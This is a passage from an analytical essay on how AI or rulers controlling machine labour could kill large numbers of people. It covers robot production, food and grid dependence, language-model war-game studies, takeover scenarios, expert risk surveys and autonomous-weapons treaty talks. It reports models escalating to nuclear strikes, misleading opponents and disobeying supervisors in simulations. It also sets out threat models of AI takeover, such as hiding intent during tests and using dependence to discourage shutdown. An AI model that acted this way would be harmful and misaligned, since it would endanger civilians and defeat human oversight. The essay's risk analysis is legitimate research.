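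Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, so humanoid robots are a better measure of whether machines could take over the remaining human jobs. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's first count of humanoids, about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Fortune (2026) reports a broader count of more than 13,000 from the research firm Omdia.

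Shipments have risen sharply since then. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly 300 percent more than a year earlier. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a different count of 19,100, up from 5,100. Lee had told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

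But few of these robots do much work. IDC (2026), another research firm, found that more than 85 percent of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In WAM's count, industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 percent of shipments in early 2026. Some of the difference may be real progress, but a paid performance could also count as a commercial use. Carmakers, among the first industrial customers, were testing from a few to a few dozen robots per plant.

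Counterpoint expects shipments of humanoid robots to exceed 50,000 in 2026. If shipments then doubled every year, manufacturers would have built about 50 million humanoids by the end of 2035, which is close to Cotra's date and consistent with her figure of tens of millions. IDC and the firm behind WAM's figures both forecast shipments of only about half a million a year by 2030. If shipments kept growing at the slower rate those forecasts imply, the total would reach 50 million around 2037.

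The robots' durability matters more than those two years. If each robot lasted a year, half of the 50 million would still be working at the end of 2035. If each lasted a week, as in Lee's example of an elbow motor that wears out, only about half a million would be. The shipment figures support Cotra's view of how fast factories can build robot bodies, but they don't cover repair costs or the quality of the hands.

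### Paying people or forcing them to work

An AI might not need to replace people if it could hire or coerce them. Cotra suggested to Lee that an AI population might live off the work of about a thousand unskilled people who wore head cameras and took instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that AI could run a society like this a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would refuse. He thought it would take far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are so spread out. If a factory needs a mineral from Chile, for example, someone has to be at the mine to do the work machines can't.

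AI Impacts similarly argues that persuading or enslaving everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries and political systems, would be much harder than winning over a small group. The argument is convincing for coercion but less so for payment, because most people work for wages without knowing much about who ultimately benefits. The first stage in Davidson and Hadshar's account would also make it normal to work under an AI's direction.

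In an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee explained why he thought money would not be enough. One reader had pointed out that an AI could earn money from remote work, hire people in cities it would never visit, and blackmail others. Lee replied that even with a trillion dollars, an AI would need a permit to build a large factory, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and workers who realized they were building a robot army would report it.

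These obstacles would be much more likely to stop an outsider than a government. An AI that ruled through a figurehead, as in Turchin's scenario, could issue its own permits and call the factory a defence project. Regimes have also kept industries going with forced labour, as Nazi Germany did with about 13 million foreigners during the Second World War. Nazi Germany needed human guards for this, but an AI could use a machine army instead.

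Cotra accepts that AI systems might take over and keep firm control while relying on people for physical work. Dependence would then delay human extinction without preventing a takeover. It would also protect some people much more than others. Even if AI needed 50 million workers, that is less than 1% of the world's population. More people would be needed to provide those workers with food, clothes and medical care, but an AI could still destroy a city that supplied nothing it used. The suicide argument is therefore a much weaker reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would kill a million people than to doubt that it would soon kill everyone.

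### Whether people could switch the machines off

Kaczynski's claim that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide" is about the opposite dependence, that of people on systems too complex to run by hand. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) groups shut-off mechanisms with other ways of limiting what an AI can do, and reports general agreement that these are at best temporary safeguards. If Kaczynski is right, a working off switch could become useless because nobody would dare to use it.

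Farming shows how much people already depend on machines. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that farm output would fall by 100 percent without people, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle, and guessed that it would fall by well over 90 percent without machines. She named three points that automation could reach in any industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce at least some output without people. At "parity", losing the AI systems would do more damage than losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

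Kaczynski's argument becomes strongest around the point where AI matches people at producing food and power. Before then, people could turn off the AI and keep using the tractors, though less efficiently. But the unwritten skills that AI at first lacked would gradually become skills that people lacked. After a generation of automated farming, only the AI would have experience of the work, even though people would still have the manuals and the machines.

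### Feeding people after a loss of industry

Nobody can measure the effects of machine labour stopping worldwide, but researchers have studied a global loss of electricity, which would be even more severe. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modelled such a loss after a solar storm, cyberattack, extreme pandemic or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. They related yields of four crops around the world to farmers' use of fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil, then calculated yields with only the inputs that would still be available.

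In the first year, farmers would have enough diesel for their machines but only about a tenth of the usual fertilizer and pesticides. After that they would have no diesel, fertilizer or pesticides, and would plough with cattle. The table gives the average fall in yield.

| Crop | First year | After stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

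Losses would be greatest on the most industrialized farmland, at up to 75 percent in parts of Central Europe. Africa would lose less, about 26 percent on average, because many of its farmers use few factory-made inputs.

These losses are much smaller than Cotra's guess of over 90 percent, and a little smaller than an earlier estimate of 60 percent that Moersdorf and colleagues cite. They expect the true losses to be larger than their figures. They had no data on whether farmers could get suitable seed, and they assumed that somebody would make hand tools and that food would still reach people to some extent. Oddly, rice appears to grow better without pesticides in their model.

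Moersdorf and colleagues did not estimate deaths, and a 45 percent smaller harvest would not necessarily starve 45 percent of people. People now eat a little over half of the world's crop calories directly, and most of the rest feeds animals or becomes fuel. If all of the smaller harvest went to people, it would roughly match the crop calories they now eat directly, but they would have to give up most meat and milk, as Moersdorf and colleagues assume.

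Survival would therefore depend largely on moving food quickly from places with a surplus to places without one, because world food reserves last only four to seven months. Even a fairly successful effort could leave a huge death toll, since losing just one person in 8,000 would mean about a million deaths.

A smaller shock in 2026 shows how closely food production depends on industry. The war with Iran disrupted supplies of fertilizer, which is made from natural gas. Fortune (2026) reports a United Nations projection of how many more people will be chronically hungry by 2030 as a result. The article's comparisons with past famines imply that the number is more than 14 million. This is a projection, and chronic hunger is not the same as starvation, but farmers in this case still had their machines, their electricity and most of their fertilizer.

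### Power failures and recovery

Loss of power can kill long before food runs out. A winter storm in February 2021 cut electricity to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, many of them for days. Officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. The rest of the country could send help, but in a worldwide failure there would be no unaffected region to send it.

Damage to an economy can also cut production by much more than the share of industry destroyed. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews which places could best withstand a global catastrophe. It cites Japan in the Second World War, where the destruction of about 30 percent of industrial capacity cut production by about 80 percent. It finds that regions with simple farming and little digital technology would cope best with a loss of infrastructure. Rich industrial countries are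 better at preventing a collapse but would find it harder to live through one.

When Russian cyberattacks disrupted the digital controls of Ukraine's power grid, operators went back to running it by hand. Jehn and colleagues note that more modern grids are less likely to allow this. An AI-dominated world would presumably have very modern grids and few people who had ever operated one manually.

Governments could protect grids against some of these dangers. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* estimates that protection against solar storms and high-altitude nuclear explosions would cost about $20 billion for the United States and $100 billion for the world. Experts still disagree about how much damage a severe solar storm would do. But stronger transformers would not help if the system controlling the grid deliberately shut it down.

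### Withholding food and power

A ruler or an AI that controlled machine labour could kill people without drones by cutting off their supplies, and outsiders might take the first days for a technical fault. A worldwide power failure would stop the AI's own data centres, but a system that ran the grid and the freight network could cut off a chosen region and keep everything else going. Neighbouring regions might have spare food but be unable to deliver it, because the same system would control the trucks.

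People could threaten in return to cut power to the data centres, which would stop without it, while people can live for weeks on stored food. This threat is strong while human workers run the power stations, but it weakens once robots run them, and it would do little against an AI with hidden or well-guarded generators.

Dependence could also deter people from resisting. Suppose switching off an AI system would certainly work but would cause one person in ten to starve. A shutdown would save lives on average only if the system otherwise had more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If half the population would starve, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent, and governments might never have evidence that strong. The case for a shutdown is weaker for smaller atrocities. If a system was going to kill a million people, a shutdown that starved two million would cost more lives than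 it saved, at least until the system killed again. A ruler who controlled the machines could commit a massacre and rely on everyone else's need for food to prevent a revolt.

Backup supplies would reduce this power. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest larger food stores, emergency plans and farming that needs fewer factory-made inputs. However, storage is expensive and could raise food prices for people who are already hungry. They also note that some small farmers still use traditional methods and could teach them to others.

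Lee would go further and bar AI from controlling weapons and essential infrastructure. One of his readers proposed banning robots with enough dexterity to maintain the power grid, so that computers would still need people. Another reader suggested allowing such robots if a person on site controlled them, with up to ten robots per operator. The first replied that inspectors could tell much more easily whether a robot had capable hands than whether it was secretly taking orders over the internet. Either rule would give up some of the cheap labour that makes robots attractive, and a country that ignored it would gain an economic advantage over those that complied.

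## War games, scenarios and expert estimates

No AI system has commanded an army, so the evidence on how one would behave is indirect. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries and recorded the models' decisions. Other writers have described in detail how AI could kill most or all people, which helps show what each route would require. In a few surveys, experts have estimated how likely such disasters are.

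### Language models in simulated crises

Many of these experiments build on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024). In each game, one language model played all eight imaginary nations through a 14-day crisis, and the researchers tested five models this way. Elbaum and Panter report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that every model was prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear attack. Those models are now several generations old.

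Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefields, were used in 95 percent of the games, and all-out nuclear attack was threatened in 76 percent. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

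GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem cautious.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in another large study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models for single decisions instead of running whole games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but threatened nuclear force 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

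These results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn, for a total of roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap probably comes from the scenarios. Payne's leaders had personalities to act out, including one that was tolerant of risk, and some were told that their opportunity might not come again. Once one side had used a nuclear weapon, the other seldom backed down.

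An attack on civilians would differ from both studies because the victims could not retaliate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closer to that situation, using a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them always wins. It tested nine models in three scenarios and four languages, 30 times each. In one scenario, the armed side would win even without launching. GPT-5.2 still launched in every English run of that scenario, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs but in none of the Japanese ones, where its reasoning often included a moral drawback that was not in the prompt.

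In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) examined harm to civilians in 90 simulated conflicts run with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose to strike civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. The models also accepted more civilian casualties as a conflict went on, with the average on Drinkall's measure rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

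### Why a game may not predict real command

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Jensen and colleagues found that models gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis prompt only 43 percent of the time, and that in 24 percent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

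Small changes to the instructions can matter even more. Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words asking a model to think about de-escalation, and its average escalation score fell by 57 percent. Nuclear actions fell to zero, though from only about six in ten games. They tested one small model, Mistral-7B, and concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But a similarly short addition can probably also make a model escalate more. A ruler who wanted a massacre would write the instructions, so whether the model refused them would matter much more than how it behaved under neutral ones.

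Menus of options also leave out most of what a real commander can do, such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Touchent presented his decision as a move in a board game, partly because several models refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. He told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win, and he never mentioned civilians, so a high launch rate may show only that the model was playing the game well.

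Few of these studies compare the models with people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis exercises. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. The students and all six models took more severe actions in the second round, which suggests that exercises of this kind push any player towards escalation.

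Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear war games, find the models' aggression unsurprising. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they point out that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Models learn from those texts but not from the private meetings where officials express doubts. They conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but little about crises that people control. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI will matter mainly by changing how human leaders think about escalation. Both arguments depend on people staying in charge, which may not be guaranteed in an AI-dominated world.

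The games are most useful for judging the risk of an accidental war, in which armies rely on AI advice and nobody wants a catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence about misaligned AI, because a system that planned to seize power would have a reason to look peaceful during tests. Payne did find that models can mislead an opponent. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but it went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of its more serious moves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. These results suggest that models can deceive and disobey inside a game, but they do not establish that any model has a lasting aim of its own.

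### The weapons that scenarios rely on

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people by who intends the killing. They tell a story for each of five categories:

- Nobody intends it. Robots gain legal rights, come to outnumber human voters and cover farmland with solar panels, and most people starve.
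- States intend it. Countries that no longer need each other's trade give tens of millions of drones automatic rules for retaliation, and a border incident grows into a world war.
- An institution intends it. A robotics company at war with its own government releases a disease against which it has vaccinated its staff.
- A small group intends it. Its members rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works.
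- AI intends it. Two AI systems win a war with the help of human supporters, build an economy that runs without people, and then use living things as raw material.

The five categories cover every case, because any such killing is either unintended or intended by someone or something, but this doesn't make any of the stories likely. The story about states doesn't explain how drones that fight each other at borders come to kill almost everyone, which is the most important step here. The dates are also ambitious. In the story about the robotics company, humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, but most of those at work in 2025 were performing, guiding visitors or collecting data.

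Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity through their numbers. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces and equal to perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies, secure property where nobody could switch them off, and build or take over military equipment.

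Karnofsky's estimate depends on how much computing power each copy needs, and current models use much more of it to think through a problem than models did a few years ago. An even larger assumption is that the copies would cooperate against people. He sets aside the question of why they would attack. Critics reply that rival AI systems would keep each other in check. He answers that this fails if the systems have more in common with one another than with their owners, which is true but restates the assumption that they would cooperate.

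The forum essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* also relies on familiar weapons. In its scenario, one misaligned AI secretly gains control of the leading AI companies and encourages governments to automate their armies and industries. The essay treats this automation as the hard part, after which the AI could easily kill people with military drones, household robots, a virus or some mixture of them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has two endings. In the one where the United States and China race each other, everyone dies. By 2030 an AI system has covered much of the land with factories and solar panels, and the remaining people are in its way. It releases biological weapons in major cities and uses drones to hunt down the few survivors. The writers say they aimed for predictive accuracy and worked forward from the present, repeatedly asking what would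 happen next, without trying to reach any particular ending.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, from a 2022 essay, an AI with no robots orders custom-made proteins over the internet and gets an unsuspecting person to combine them. The proteins build a tiny factory, which makes better factories, which make self-replicating machines the size of bacteria. These spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offered this as a minimum because he thought a more intelligent system would think of something better. In his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the AI spreads an engineered disease first, and molecular machines come later.

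The table lists these scenarios in the same order.

| Scenario | What kills most people | Needs nanomachines | Needs robots or drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect of a machine economy | Hunger and pollution | No | Yes |
| War between states | Drones and the wider war | No | Yes |
| Company against government | Disease | No | Yes |
| Small group of attackers | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
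| AI takeover with human supporters | War, then the harvesting of living things | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Hundreds of millions of AI copies | Any of several weapons | No | Probably, though human allies could help |
| Familiar weapons under one AI | Drones, robots or disease | No | Yes |
| Race between the United States and China | Disease, then drones | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario | Nanomachines | Yes | No |

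Only Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario depends on nanomachines. With them, the AI would not have to build a robot industry first, but it would have to solve, in secret and with few chances to experiment, problems that no laboratory has solved. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could solve most of them by calculation. The carbon experiments in Ottawa give some reason to doubt this, because researchers could not confidently predict from theory which of two bonds would break.

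Drones are rarely the main killer in these stories. When nearly everyone dies, disease tends to cause most of the deaths and drones kill the survivors, which fits Turchin's view that drones alone are unlikely to cause extinction. Someone who wanted to kill a million people in one city or ethnic group might instead rely mainly on drones, because disease is hard to confine.

### RAND's study of extinction

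In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization that has long studied nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate overheating of the climate. They could not describe a case in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but they could not rule one out.

Their main reason is that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. An attack that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the team considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. They also thought an AI could cause extinction only if it had that goal, controlled important physical systems, deceived people while it prepared, and kept itself running after its human maintainers had died. In Scientific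 American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that he worries more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI doom.

None of RAND's three cases deals with drone swarms or nanomachines. An AI that combined several weapons, and sent robots after the survivors as in *AI 2027*, would also avoid some of the difficulty Vermeer's team found in killing the last few people. Above all, the study's threshold is extinction, which is far higher than mass casualties. A plan that left 800,000 survivors would fail by RAND's standard even though it killed nearly everyone.

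### What experts have estimated

The only well-known survey with separate figures for nanotechnology weapons is from 2008. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used an informal questionnaire to ask participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks how likely various disasters were before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause | At least a million deaths | At least a billion deaths | Extinction |
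|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |

The participants thought weapons much more dangerous than accidents, as Freitas and Drexler had. But people who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are likely to take such risks unusually seriously, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. The medians are also hard to reconcile, because the estimated chance of extinction is higher for nanotechnology weapons than for all wars combined, even though war is the most obvious occasion for using such weapons.

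In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance that nanotechnology would permanently end civilization within a century at 0.01 percent, one five-hundredth of the Oxford median for extinction from nanotechnology weapons alone. Laboratory results changed far too little in the seven years between the two estimates to explain the gap, so the difference mostly reflects how little evidence there is to base an estimate on.

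More recent surveys ask about AI in general. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 percent for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, and had them debate for months. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12 percent among experts and about 2 percent among superforecasters.

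None of these surveys gives a figure for autonomous weapons to compare with Turchin's guess of 1 percent. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent academic review, includes experts' judgements of likelihood "where available", but few are available for the weapons discussed here.

### Where scenario writers and forecasters disagree

A detailed story can feel more convincing than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance. Forecasters tend to give this point a lot of weight. Scenario writers answer that many different stories can lead to the same outcome, so the low probability of any one story does not make the outcome improbable. Both points are correct, but neither is enough to estimate the total probability of the outcome.

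A reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* distinguished forecasts from "exploratory engineering", which shows that something could work under certain assumptions, even if almost nobody expects all of them to hold. Karnofsky's and Yudkowsky's arguments are exploratory engineering. *AI 2027* is intended as a forecast, so it is fairer to judge it by whether its events happen on time.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This is a good reason to distrust low risk estimates that depend on slow AI progress, but a weaker reason to distrust those that depend on the difficulty of killing people, because a forecaster who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about that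 difficulty.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the attacker superhuman abilities while everyone else's abilities stay the same. If defenders had powerful AI too, he argues, death by biological weapons would be "far from the slam-dunk" that the story describes. His objection is strongest where several groups control comparable systems, but it would not hold if all the defences ran on the attacking AI, as in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*.

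The tournament's low forecasts also don't measure the risk of smaller disasters. Its threshold for a catastrophe was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Drones could kill a million people, or even fifty million, and the event would not count towards its estimates of catastrophe or extinction.

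## The record of treaties and rules for autonomous and nanoscale weapons

A treaty could reduce these dangers even if governments disagree about how likely they are. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2013, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing rules that may or may not be binding. For nanoscale weapons, there are only proposals and older treaties that happen to cover some of the possible weapons.

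### From 2013 to the decision of 21 November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the members called for an informal meeting of experts. After three meetings, they set up a formal expert group in 2016. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that the members declined to start treaty negotiations that year and agreed only to keep talking.

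In 2023 the group was given the more definite task of working to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for ten days a year. Its drafts, including the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025, carried the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any country could reopen any paragraph until the end.

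The United States and Russia weakened UN safeguards on AI weapons in September 2026. Their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, with cameras off and no outside observers, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed requirements that the weapons behave predictably and reliably and that people review AI-chosen targets before an attack.

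Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists other cuts. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or the ability to explain and trace a machine's decisions. It refers only to international humanitarian law (the laws of war), while the draft covered all international law. It keeps the definition of an autonomous weapon and the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. It also still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, but Italy's delegate noted in a United Nations transcript that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly".

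Support for binding rules grew in the meantime. By September, 76 states wanted negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. In 2025 the UN General Assembly had urged the members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for the negotiations themselves. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* names the five as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Such resolutions are not binding, but they show how few governments are openly opposed.

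The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same morning because Russia objected to letting the European Union and civil society groups take part as observers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), which was not enough because the conference decides by consensus.

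Early on 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" an agreement by 2028 (Associated Press, carried by WFTV). The conference president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group will recommend whether the agreement should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a treaty was still possible.

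The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 mandate because it requires the group to write an agreement instead of listing what one might contain. But decisions in 2028 will again require consensus, and the mandate doesn't make it harder for Russia or the United States to object.

Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction in November but thought the American delegates had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. It lists European and NATO countries among those open to a new protocol, but also names Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding deal. France may appear in both groups because it had told a preparatory meeting in September that the next mandate could be one for negotiations but that it would accept less.

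### Existing law or new limits

Russia mainly argues that existing law already covers these weapons. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons might reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply, through specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India warned against stigmatizing a technology that is still changing fast.

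Austria replied that leaving the details to each country would produce many conflicting interpretations of the same law. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) made the fullest case for new rules and proposed two additions to the draft. The first would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people or are set off by a person's presence. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender.

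The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These remain military objects, whereas a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and stop being one an hour later. A machine may not detect that change. The rule would have prohibited the July attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

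Opponents also argue that armies need autonomy for defence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that David van Weel of NATO said people could not stop an attacking drone swarm without AI. He is probably right that people would be too slow. But an attacking drone is a military object by nature, so the Red Cross rules would allow machines to shoot it down. The argument for flexibility is stronger against detailed technical standards, which might be out of date before enough countries ratified them, than against a ban on targeting people.

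Specific rules would also be easier to enforce after an attack. A commander whose drone hit a bus can claim to have thought soldiers were on board, and a court would then have to establish what the commander knew. If the rule bans weapons that target people, the court only has to establish what the weapon does. Neither kind of rule stops a government or its forces from ignoring the law, as Russian drone operators did around Kherson.

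### Whether the rules would reach mass killing

The changes in September matter more for ordinary warfare than for mass killing. Nothing in the published accounts of the text suggests a limit on how many autonomous weapons a country may own. A government could build the five million drones that might kill a million people without breaking any rule until it used them. Deliberately killing civilians is already a crime with any weapon, so a ruler who plans to do it has already decided to break the law. The dispute over whether swarms count as weapons of mass destruction doesn't matter here because this convention covers conventional weapons.

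The rules might not apply to a government that attacked people within its own borders. The convention covers civil wars but excludes riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. If a government sent drones to attack unarmed protesters, it would violate human rights law and perhaps commit crimes against humanity, but the convention would not apply. The Red Cross committee warned in August that police forces might acquire weapons that target people. Narrowing the text to the laws of war makes it harder to cover attacks outside armed conflict.

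The committee's proposed ban on targeting people would do much more to prevent mass killing, because it would cover development as well as use. An attacker who wants to kill a million people must first have a large stock of weapons that can recognize people. If the main military powers kept to the ban, there would be fewer such weapons for a dictator to use, a thief to steal or a misaligned AI to take over. The ban would not remove the danger, though, because a legal stock of drones built to attack vehicles might need only different recognition software to target people. If Choussat is right that finding any human being is an easy task for a machine, the conversion could be quick.

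### Why compliance is hard to check

Nuclear inspectors can often verify compliance by taking measurements. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers who study a neural network's internal workings cannot yet show what it is doing in a way that other experts would accept as proof.

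Two physically identical drones can differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval before attacking. If 1 percent of a fleet carried forbidden software, an inspector who could recognize it would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example by checking 300 drones at random (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the owner could load the forbidden software onto the whole fleet after the inspection.

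Hardware gives some clues about whether an operator controls a drone. Russia's later V2U drones, for example, have no modems. But a drone with a radio may still choose its own targets. A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a working link to an operator, and inspectors could check for the link, but they could not check whether the drone waits for the operator's approval before attacking.

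The materials are even harder to control than the software. Attack drones need only motors, batteries, cameras and small computers that also go into consumer goods, not a material like plutonium. Five million 100-gram drones would weigh less than 1 percent as much as the chemical weapons that governments have declared and destroyed under international inspection.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud, who had written in the 1990s about nanotechnology arms races, and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann suggested checking attacks instead of weapons. Each time an operator approved a strike, the control station would store a record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would also compute a short code from the record, and the government would deposit that code with an international body. If investigators suspected that a machine had acted alone, they could demand the record, compute its code again, and compare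 it with the deposited one. The codes would differ if anyone had altered the record.

This would work best between governments that wanted to prove their good behaviour. It would expose a record that somebody had changed afterwards, but not one that was false from the start or an attack that nobody recorded. A government committing a massacre would refuse to hand anything over.

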